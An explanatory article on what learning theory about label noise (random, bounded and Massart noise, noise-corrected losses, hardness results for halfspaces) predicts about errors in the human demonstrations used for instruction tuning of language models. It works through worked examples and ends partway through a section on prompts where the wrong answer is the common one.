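# What classical label-noise theory predicts about flawed demonstrations in instruction tuning

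## What does it mean to treat a flawed demonstration as label noise?

In instruction tuning, developers train a language model to imitate example answers to instructions. A prompt and its example answer form a demonstration. People write many of these answers and make mistakes in some of them. Learning theorists, who study mathematically when a learner can recover a rule from examples, have worked on wrong training examples since the 1980s under the name "label noise". Their theorems give conditions under which a learner can still find the right rule. Whether those theorems apply to instruction tuning depends on how we describe a flawed answer in their terms.

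One of the five sample demonstrations printed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains a small error. A hired contractor wrote it for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. The prompt contained a news passage about American unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend. In the passage, weekly claims for unemployment benefit had risen from 866,000 to 870,000, but the contractor wrote, "Jobless claims have increased from 860,000 to 870,000." The answer follows the requested format and the trend is real, but the stated increase is two and a half times the actual one. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of such answers, in which one number in ten is miscopied. Will the model copy numbers correctly, or will it miscopy one in ten?

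### How demonstrations enter training

Developers start with a model pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on demonstrations, so that it gives high probability to the answers people wrote. Developers then train the model on judgements of its own answers. Any such round is a second feedback stage, whether the judgements are people's preferences between outputs, automatic checks of correctness or scores from a teacher model.

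About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 of InstructGPT's training prompts. They also ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt in a second set of 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to produce outputs with high predicted scores.

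That order is still the usual one, though the judgements have changed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT followed by preference-based training as the common template. It describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as a later variant that trains on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 also used no reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says they used only reinforcement-learning prompts whose answers could be checked automatically for correctness, partly because noise in a learned reward model could swamp the training signal.

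During SFT, nothing in the training signal marks the miscopied 860,000 as an error, so the model is trained to imitate it like the words around it. In a second stage, a person or a program can give the model a lower score when it produces that number.

### What log loss reproduces

The quantity that SFT minimises is log loss. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, the loss on one demonstration is −log p(y | x), and the objective is the average over prompts and demonstrated answers:

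L(p) = −E[log p(y | x)]

With natural logarithms, an answer adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. Because the model generates an answer token by token, log p(y | x) is itself a sum of the log probabilities of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Suppose that for the first number in the unemployment answer, nine demonstrators in ten write the correct figure, 866,000, and the tenth writes 860,000. A model that gives 866,000 the probability p has an average log loss of −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p) at that point. This loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. A model that wrote the correct number 99 times in 100 would be more accurate than the demonstrators, but its loss would be higher, at about 0.47.

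The same holds for any set of possible answers. Let q(y | x) be the distribution of answers that demonstrators give. Log loss equals the entropy of q, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the model's distribution p, which is the average of log(q/p) over demonstrated answers. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So with unlimited demonstrations and a model flexible enough to represent q, log loss is lowest when the model reproduces q, errors included. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, states this equivalence for an "expert" whose response counts as the golden answer, but the algebra is the same when the expert is wrong.

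When a model cannot represent q exactly, minimising log loss makes it spread its probability over all the answers in the data, because the divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some demonstrator gives. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model* (2024) calls this behaviour "mass-covering" and argues that it gives too much weight to rare answers.

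How often a user sees the error also depends on how the developer generates text from the trained model. If the developer samples from the model's probabilities, the wrong figure of 860,000 appears one time in ten. Under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next token, the error disappears because nine demonstrators in ten were right. If six in ten had made the error, greedy decoding would have produced it every time.

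### The learning-theory setting

Learning theory usually starts with a simpler task than writing an answer. Suppose each input is a news passage with a one-sentence summary, and its label is 1 if the numbers in the summary match the passage and 0 otherwise. The target rule gives every input its correct label. The learner receives labelled examples and picks a rule from its hypothesis class, the set of rules it can express. The error of the chosen rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target rule on a new input from the same source.

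The standard guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines it, the algorithm must output a rule whose error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every target rule in some class, every distribution of inputs and every ε and δ below one half. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 in 100 randomly drawn training sets must lead to a rule that errs on fewer than 5% of new inputs, which leaves 1 in 100 for unlucky draws. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of an input and the size of the target rule, which excludes algorithms that succeed by seeing practically everything.

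When the person labelling the examples can make mistakes, Diochnos distinguishes a rule's error from its disagreement rate. Error measures how often the rule differs from the target rule, while the disagreement rate measures how often it differs from the labels the learner receives. If a labeller flips 10% of the labels, the target rule has an error of zero and a disagreement rate of 10%. The learner can observe only disagreement, but a guarantee under noise is still about error.

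How well a learner can do depends on which examples are mislabelled. Under random noise, each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, the noise rate, whatever the input. For example, a labeller might hit the wrong key on one item in twenty, whether the items are easy or hard.

Bounded noise, or Massart noise, allows the probability of a wrong label to vary with the input, as long as it stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. Labels may then be wrong more often for long passages than for short ones, but the correct label is still more likely than a wrong one for every input.

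Under adversarial noise, wrong examples can appear anywhere in the data and be as harmful as possible, but their share of the data is limited. In some versions the examples an adversary may alter are selected at random, and in others the adversary chooses them.

### Matching the demonstrators or matching a clean expert

A developer who hopes SFT will work despite errors might want the model to do as well as the people who wrote the demonstrations, or as well as a clean expert, who answers as those people do but without the errors. The clean expert plays the same role for written answers that the target rule plays for labels.

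The miscopied number is no obstacle to the first goal, since a model that writes 860,000 one time in ten has matched its demonstrators perfectly. Minimizing log loss also works for this goal with finite data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem about a learner that picks the model with the lowest log loss from a finite class Π, which is assumed to contain the demonstrator. After n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between that model's answers and the demonstrator's is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

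They then suppose that the demonstrator is noisy, and write its behaviour at each step of an answer as a mixture:

noisy expert = (1 − η) × clean expert + η × noise

On data from this mixture, the theorem guarantees only that the trained model is close to the noisy expert. Sriraman and colleagues want to bound a different quantity, regret, which is the clean expert's expected reward minus the trained model's. In learning theory, noise tolerance concerns this second goal.

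Good imitation is easy to confuse with good answers because the usual measure of progress in SFT tracks imitation. Demonstrations held out for testing come from the same writers and contain the same errors, so a low loss on them is evidence of good imitation. In InstructGPT, loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after a single pass through the data, yet further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings, and Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen. Errors in the demonstrations need not be the cause, since overconfidence can also raise log loss. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which deals with verified demonstrations, gives a counterexample in which minimising log loss fails to serve the aim of passing the verifier.

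Another difficulty with the second goal is that the data alone do not identify the clean expert. Log loss treats a minority answer the same way whether it is legitimate variety, as when one story in ten about a frog begins in a pond, or a mistake, as when one summary in ten gives 860,000. A noise model supplies the missing assumption, for instance that the correct answer is always the more common one, and its guarantees depend on that assumption being true of the people who wrote the data.

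### Labels, errors and units in text

Applying a noise model to demonstrations requires deciding what counts as the label. It could be the whole answer, but two careful contractors will seldom write the same summary. A given answer may therefore occur only once in the data, and then it makes little sense to ask which answer the majority gave. The label could instead be a single token, with the prompt and the preceding text as its input. This reading fits log loss, which is a sum over tokens. But random and bounded noise models assume that only labels are corrupted, and a written answer violates this assumption from its first mistake, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for every token after it.

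Either way, there are far more than two possible labels, while the theory's best-known results, including those in Diochnos's chapter, are for two. With two labels, the correct label stops being the more common one when the noise rate reaches one half, but the threshold can differ when there are many labels. If 40% of demonstrators write the correct figure, 866,000, and the others scatter over dozens of different miscopied figures, the correct figure is still the most common.

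Someone must also decide what counts as wrong. The same contractor's first bullet point gave the April jobless rate as 15%, where the passage had "near 15%", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is an error. Another contractor's shopping list begins with "ucchini", a misspelling that wouldn't mislead a shopper. The standard can also change within a project. When a user's request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A demonstration could therefore follow the rule its writer was given but be wrong under the rule used to judge the model. Contractors who ranked outputs agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so for many prompts there may be no single target rule they would all accept.

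A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong, but it is less clear what counts as a wrong label when the demonstration also includes working. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a program to insert errors into solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and varied the correctness of the working and of the final answer separately. In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and 6 students have both, so the class has 18 students. One corruption replaces the 6 with an 8 and carries the error through. The table compares this corruption with the two mixed cases, in which only the working or only the final answer is wrong, and uses 24 as an example of a wrong final answer.

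| Working in the demonstration | Final answer | Faulty step | Verdict from the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 | first | wrong |
| 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 18 | first | right |
| 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 24 | none | wrong |

A developer who filters demonstrations by their final answers would keep the second row and discard the third, although the third has the better working. Readers will also disagree about whether one or both of the steps in the first row are wrong, because the second step is valid arithmetic on a false premise.

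For text, a statement that "5% of the data is wrong" has no definite meaning unless the unit is specified. The unemployment answer has twenty words, one of which is wrong. In a dataset made up entirely of such answers, the noise rate would be 5% by word, 50% by bullet point and 100% by answer. The rate per answer also rises with length. If each step of a solution has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a fifty-step solution contains at least one error about 64% of the time.

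A noise rate is an average, even when its unit is specified, whereas bounded noise is a condition on each input separately. With an error rate of 5% per word, every demonstrator could still write 860,000 at that one place in the answer. A model that fits their data will then write it too, whether it samples or decodes greedily.

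## What can be learned when errors are random?

If labels are wrong at random, a learner can still find the correct rule as long as fewer than half of them are wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved this for a finite set of candidate rules. Their running example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During the training period, officers search every traveller and record whether each one is a smuggler. A search is occasionally wrong because the officers overlook a stash or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. Each record has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others, and nobody knows which records are wrong.

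With perfect records, the official could pick any rule that agrees with all of them. A single wrong record may leave no such rule, so Angluin and Laird's official picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. If η is below one half and there are enough travellers, that rule is very probably close to the correct one. If η is exactly one half, each record is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the records contain no information about the correct rule.

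### Why counting disagreements works

Suppose a rule has true error e. It can disagree with a recorded label because the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or because the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two labels. Adding the two probabilities gives

observed disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

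With 20% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, a rule with 5% error disagrees with 23%, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. Noise adds the same amount to every rule's count and shrinks the differences between rules by the same factor, so the rules stay in the same order. Diochnos points out that this is true even if none of the available rules is perfect.

The formula also lets the learner estimate the noise rate. If the correct rule is among the candidates, it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels and no other rule is expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4 as an upper bound on η, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, stopping when the lowest observed rate is clearly below the bound.

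### What noise costs in examples

In a small sample, a bad rule can have fewer disagreements than the correct one by luck. On average the correct rule leads any rule with error ε or more by at least ε(1 − 2η). If every rule's observed rate is within half that gap of its expected rate, no bad rule can win. Bounding the chance that any of N rules strays further than this gives a sufficient number of examples:

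m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and η_b, which is below one half, is an upper bound on the noise rate. The table applies the formula to a million candidate rules, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and η_b equal to the true noise rate.

| Noise rate | Lead of a perfect rule over one with 5% error | Cost factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
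| 0% | 5 points | 1 | 15,300 |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 | 42,500 |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 | 382,000 |
| 45% | 0.5 points | 100 | 1.53 million |

The factor is squared because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many. Moderate noise therefore requires relatively few extra examples, and the number needed rises steeply only when the noise rate is near one half. The size of the rule set matters much less, since a thousand times as many rules would raise each count by about 36%.

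The absolute numbers are higher than necessary. With clean labels, about 370 examples are enough here if the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of them. For noisy labels, Laird's 1987 dissertation, on which the paper is based, had already given a better bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The theorem also does not provide a method for finding the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-hard even for rules that require some subset of yes-or-no features to be present. They also gave an efficient algorithm for a larger family that includes these rules. It avoids this search by testing each condition separately.

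### More than two possible answers

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and having more possible labels can make noise easier to tolerate. Suppose there are k labels, and that errors spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones. The correct label then appears with probability 1 − η and each wrong label with probability η/(k − 1). The correct label is the most common as long as

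η < (k − 1)/k

This limit is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that neural networks can tolerate noise up to this limit without special treatment, if their estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow. In their experiments with ten classes of images, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%.

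For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit on the error rate would be 99.998%. Even if 80% of demonstrators chose a wrong token at random, the correct token would have a 20% share and each wrong one about 0.0016%. If two demonstrators chose the same token, it would almost certainly be the correct one.

That conclusion depends on errors being spread out. Someone who miscopies 866,000 is likely to write another six-digit number, and probably a similar one. If a fraction s of all errors goes to the most popular wrong answer, the correct answer is the most common only while 1 − η > sη, or η < 1/(1 + s). The limit is two thirds if half of the errors coincide, and one half again if they all do, however large the vocabulary. Priebe and colleagues tested the last case by creating each wrong label by replacing the correct one with the next class in a fixed order, and the limit for their ten-class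 networks fell to one half.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled copies of images to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 100 random labels for every clean one, the correct digit made up about 11% of an image's labels, compared with 10% if every label were random. A convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others, and it fell only when the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

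To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were 50. The whole training set grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 to 1/51, a factor of 51/11, and the square of that factor is 21.5. The inverse-square relationship in Angluin and Laird's bound is therefore a fair guide here, although their theorem covers only two labels.

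### Sampling and greedy decoding

Angluin and Laird's learner outputs a single rule that gives each input one label, whereas SFT trains a model to reproduce the demonstrators' whole distribution of answers. If the model fits that distribution exactly, sampling from it produces mistakes at the demonstrators' error rate η, and more demonstrations of the same quality won't lower that rate. Greedy decoding from the same model gives the correct answer as long as η is below the limit for the number of labels. The theory's tolerance of random noise therefore applies to greedy decoding but not to sampling.

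Developers can also choose something in between by setting the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. At temperature 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so a model that miscopies 866,000 as 860,000 in 10% of samples at temperature 1 would do so in about 1.2% of samples at 0.5.

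*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states both halves of this as theorems. It assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator picked at random for each prompt. A model that minimises log loss then reproduces the average of the demonstrators' behaviour, so when it samples at temperature 1 its expected reward cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. But if a single demonstrator usually answers correctly and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random, the model outperforms that demonstrator at a low enough temperature.

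An experiment with a real language model gave results consistent with this. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ten million short texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a false belief about every remaining fact, such as the wrong country for a person. Each expert's false beliefs were chosen independently of the other experts'. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the test statements correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' level.

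The researchers varied the number of experts because a single expert repeats the same false beliefs. Errors scatter only when the group is large and its members are independent. The researchers also warn that real nonexperts often share misconceptions, and that when they do, a majority vote may give the wrong answer.

Sampling is riskier when answers are long. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a yes-or-no answer reached in d noisy steps has an advantage over guessing that shrinks as (1 − 2η)^d.

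### Correcting the loss when the noise rates are known

A developer who knew how often demonstrators make each kind of error could change the training objective instead of the decoding. If demonstrators swap the two figures 10% of the time, and the model gives 866,000 the probability p, then a demonstrator who followed the model and made such swaps would write 866,000 with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. The developer would fit this adjusted probability, rather than p itself, to the demonstrations. Since 866,000 appears in 90% of them, the best fit is p = 1, and the trained model writes the correct figure even when it samples.

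Patrini, Rozza and colleagues call this forward correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). For k labels, it uses a k × k noise matrix, where each entry is the probability that a given correct label turns into a given recorded one. They proved that if the matrix is known and invertible, minimising the corrected loss on noisy data gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean data.

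Another method, backward correction, changes the loss on each example. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked it out for two labels in 2013. When both labels have the same noise rate, their formula is

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the recorded label − η × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over the random errors, this corrected loss equals the loss the developer would have computed from correct labels. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies chance fluctuations, so the developer still needs extra data.

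Correction can help where a majority vote fails. Suppose someone checks whether the numbers in summaries match their passages, but approves 60% of the faulty summaries and rejects 10% of the sound ones. Most summaries of both kinds are then approved, so a learner that follows the majority label will approve everything. But sound summaries are approved 90% of the time and faulty ones 60%, so a learner given these rates can accept only summaries whose probability of approval is above 75%. Natarajan and colleagues proved that such corrections work whenever the two error rates add up to less than one. On synthetic data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

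The main difficulty is knowing the noise rates. Natarajan and colleagues chose theirs by testing values on held-out data. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix of rates from the noisy labels alone, by finding inputs that clearly belong to one class and using the probabilities the model assigned to the other labels for those inputs. They found that estimating the matrix was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness. They also noted that a large network should in principle need no correction, because random noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, though correction may help when data are limited.

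For language models, the matrix becomes very large. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) extends forward correction to text by using a matrix at each token position, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion entries per position. In this matrix, the chance of an error also depends only on the correct token. In practice, it may depend on the surrounding text too, since a writer may be far more likely to replace a 6 with a 0 in a long figure than in the name of a motorway.

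### Where averaging runs out

Errors cancel only if many examples bear on the same rule. The inputs can all differ, because one rule can cover many of them. For example, "copy the number from the passage" applies to thousands of different passages. Ten contractors who each miscopy a different number still provide plenty of evidence for that rule.

An obscure date that appears in one demonstration is different, because nothing else in the data bears on it. For F unrelated yes-or-no facts there are 2^F possible sets of answers, so the logarithm of N in Angluin and Laird's bound grows in proportion to F, and so does the number of examples. Each fact needs several demonstrations of its own. If each demonstration has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority answer is wrong about 6% of the time with five demonstrations and about 2% with nine. At 40% noise, the majority of nine is still wrong 27%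 of the time.

SFT data often contain only one answer per prompt, so there are no other answers to outvote a mistake. If the model memorises that answer, it will give it a high probability, and greedy decoding will repeat any mistake in it. Priebe and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. For an isolated fact, the model's best protection is probably what it learned in pretraining, which none of these theorems covers.

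Some rules that are easy to learn from clean data appear to be computationally very hard to learn from noisy data, even when the data contain enough information. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, proved that any class of rules that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable with random noise at any rate below one half. In a statistical query, the learner requests the probability that a random labelled example has some property, for instance that its passage is long and its label is 1. It receives an answer accurate to within a set tolerance and never sees individual examples. Random noise shifts these probabilities in a predictable way, so the learner can recover the clean values from noisy data. The number of examples needed again grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². Almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable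 from clean data can be learned efficiently from statistical queries.

The notable exception was parity. A parity function depends on an unknown subset of n bits and equals 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. With clean labels, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and a learner can find the subset by solving the equations. Solving them means adding them together, which also adds their errors. With 10% noise, the sum of 20 equations is correct only 50.6% of the time.

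Statistical queries don't help either, as Kearns proved that no efficient learner can use them to find a parity function. On uniformly random inputs, any two different parity functions disagree half the time, so a guess with only one bit wrong matches the true function no more often than a random guess does.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. For 100 bits and 10% noise, Angluin and Laird's bound requires only about 930 random examples, but the learner would have to compare 2^100 rules. No efficient method is known, and cryptographers have built systems on the assumption that none exists.

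SFT is somewhat like a statistical-query learner, since each training step averages over a batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues attributed their networks' robustness to this averaging, which roughly cancels the effects of random labels. Averaging helps little with a rule like parity, where a nearly correct guess gets no partial credit. Few instructions require computing a parity, but the check digit on a bank card is similar because changing any one of the other digits changes it.

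Kearns also relaxed the assumption that the noise rate is constant. The rate can vary over time, as when a contractor becomes careless late in the day, and learning is still possible if the average stays below one half. The learner only has to shuffle the examples, which makes a burst of errors look much like errors scattered throughout the data. But the noise must still be independent of the input, so the contractor has to be as likely to make a mistake on an easy prompt as on a hard one.

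## What changes when errors concentrate on certain prompts?

Contractors rarely make mistakes at the same rate on every prompt. Copying a figure from a short passage is easier than picking the right one out of a dozen similar figures in a long passage. Learning theorists model such cases as bounded noise. If the correct answer is still the most common one on every prompt, a learner with enough data can recover it almost as well as under random noise. On any prompt where a wrong answer is the most common, more data only reinforces the mistake.

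### Why the target rule remains the best rule

Let η(x) be the probability that the label of input x is wrong. Under bounded noise, η(x) can vary between inputs but never exceeds a limit η, which is below one half. The learner does not know η(x) for any input. Random noise is the special case in which η(x) equals η for every input.

The condition comes from Massart and Nédélec's *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (2006), though Sloan had described an equivalent model in 1988. In Sloan's version, an adversary receives a random fraction η of the examples and decides whether to label each one correctly. Because the adversary cannot choose which examples to receive, the correct label keeps its majority on every input.

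To see what a learner can recover, compare the target rule f with some other rule h when there are two labels. Where the two rules agree, they disagree with the recorded labels equally often. Where they differ, f disagrees with the recorded label with probability η(x) and h with probability 1 − η(x), so h does worse by 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over inputs gives

disagreement of h − disagreement of f = E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}]

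The last factor is 1 where the rules differ and 0 elsewhere. Since 1 − 2η(x) is always positive, no rule has a lower disagreement rate than the target.

However, noisy labels can rank rules other than the target in the wrong order, which never happens under random noise. Suppose half of the summaries in a dataset are short, with 5% of their labels wrong, and half are long, with 40% wrong. A rule that errs on 10% of all inputs, all of them short, has an excess disagreement rate of 9 points. A rule that errs on 30% of all inputs, all of them long, has an excess of only 6 points. A learner choosing between these two would pick the second, which makes three times as many errors. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, therefore assume a learner that can express any rule, and warn that their result may fail for a restricted set.

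They also proved that a rule's error is at most its excess disagreement rate divided by 1 − 2η. With a limit of 40% on η, an excess of 6 points can mean an error as high as 30%, as it does here.

Errors concentrated on certain prompts require a similar number of examples to random noise. In both cases, the number needed for a given error grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². Massart and Nédélec measured the size of a rule set by its VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If the set contains the target and n is large enough, the rule with the fewest disagreements has an expected excess of order V/(n(1 − 2η)), up to a logarithmic factor. Converting this excess into error requires dividing by 1 − 2η again, which gives the squared factor.

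### Letting a few prompts approach a coin toss

A fixed limit is a strict condition, since one rare kind of prompt that leaves contractors almost guessing can push the limit close to one half. Tsybakov's condition allows η(x) to come arbitrarily close to one half if such inputs are rare enough. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, write it as

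P[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t from 0 to 1/2

where A is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of inputs may have an error rate of 40% or more, and at most 1% may have a rate of 49% or more. With α = 2/3, these shares fall to 1% and 0.01%. As α approaches 1, the condition approaches bounded noise.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) studies a learner that estimates the probability of each label and picks the more probable one, as a model trained with log loss and decoded greedily does. Such a learner can pick the wrong label only if its estimate is off by at least the distance between the true probability and one half. If every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the learner is right wherever η(x) is below 45%. Its remaining errors fall on near-ties, which are rare by assumption and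 so add little to its disagreement rate.

On some prompts, annotators may be as likely to give a wrong answer as a right one. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, cite evidence that human annotators, especially non-experts, often guess at random when an example is hard to classify. Random guesses contain no information about the right answer, so a learner can get those examples right only by extending a rule from other inputs.

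### Finding the rule efficiently

The guarantees so far don't account for computing time. Most of what theorists know about computation under bounded noise concerns halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted features of an input and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, a halfspace that checks summaries might weight the length of the summary and the number of figures in it that don't appear in the passage.

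Efficient algorithms for learning halfspaces from clean labels, or from labels with random noise, have existed for decades. Under bounded noise, the efficient algorithms known before 2019 had useful guarantees only when the inputs followed a convenient distribution, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. For arbitrary inputs, none could guarantee even a 49% disagreement rate, barely better than guessing, when no input had more than a 1% chance of being mislabeled.

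Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found an efficient algorithm that reaches an error of η + ε. They measure error against the noisy labels, so this error is a disagreement rate in Diochnos's terms. The target rule attains the lowest possible value, which is the average of η(x).

Their paper also explains why methods for random noise can fail under bounded noise. Under random noise, if no input lies too close to the target's boundary, a learner can find good weights by minimising a single convex loss, a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is easy to reach. They proved that for any such loss, the weights that minimise it can be hardly better than a guess under bounded noise. Log loss is convex for a linear model, so logistic regression can fail even though the target is still the best rule. A linear model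 cannot match error rates that vary freely between inputs, and fitting it to them may shift its boundary. A model flexible enough to represent those rates does not have this problem.

The algorithm minimises a convex loss but uses the resulting halfspace only for inputs far from the boundary, where the disagreement rate is at most about η. It then repeats the process on the remaining inputs and outputs a list of halfspaces to apply in order.

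The gap between η and the optimum can be large. Suppose 1% of the inputs are of one kind, and contractors mislabel 20% of those inputs and no others. The target then disagrees with 0.2% of the labels, but the learned rule could disagree with 20% and still meet the guarantee.

Later work suggests that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in general. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can get its error below some constant fraction of η, even when the target disagrees with only a tiny fraction of the labels. Nasser and Tiegel raised that lower bound to η itself, even when the great majority of examples have no noise. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), extends the constant-fraction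 result to every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that Learning with Errors, a problem about solving noisy linear equations, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

These proofs use input distributions constructed to be difficult. With Gaussian inputs, an efficient algorithm can come close to the optimum if η is well below one half and neither label is too rare.

### What the margin result covers

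Another helpful assumption is that every input, scaled to length one or less, lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the target's boundary. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches error η + ε with about 1/(γε)² examples, matching the best known figure for random noise. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 examples, compared with 80 million for the best earlier method, ignoring constants and logarithms. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) obtains the same figure. Diakonikolas and Zarifis note there that a learner with unlimited computing time would need only about 1/(γ²ε) examples, or 2,000 here.

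The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues adjusts its weights after each example to favour the recorded label. If η is 20%, the adjustment is four times as large when the algorithm's current rule disagrees with the label as when it agrees. On an input with an error rate of exactly 20%, a correct rule agrees with four labels in five and disagrees with one, so the adjustments cancel. A wrong rule disagrees with four labels in five, so the adjustments add up to a strong correction. On inputs with less noise, a correct rule is reinforced somewhat, which does no harm. The algorithm also gives more weight to inputs near its current boundary.

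The paper's subtitle, "Massart is No Harder than Random", refers only to the number of examples needed to reach a disagreement rate of η + ε. Under random noise, η is the lowest possible rate, so η + ε is nearly optimal. Under bounded noise, the lowest possible rate may be far below η, and the hardness results still apply to reaching it. The theorem also requires a linear target, a margin, two labels and an error rate of at most η on every input.

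Being limited to two labels is a serious restriction when applying a result to language models. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025) proves that with three or more labels, efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot always learn the best linear rule. This holds even if errors depend only on the correct label and the learner knows their rates.

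Worst-case results may be too pessimistic about pretrained models, whose internal features already separate many kinds of input. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained image model, using human labels, 40% of which were wrong. The classifier labeled 95.7% of test images correctly without any correction for noise.

### When the usual answer is wrong

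All these results assume that the correct label is the more common one on every input. To see what happens when that assumption fails, suppose 20% of all demonstrations contain a wrong answer, and each prompt has one correct answer and one tempting wrong one.

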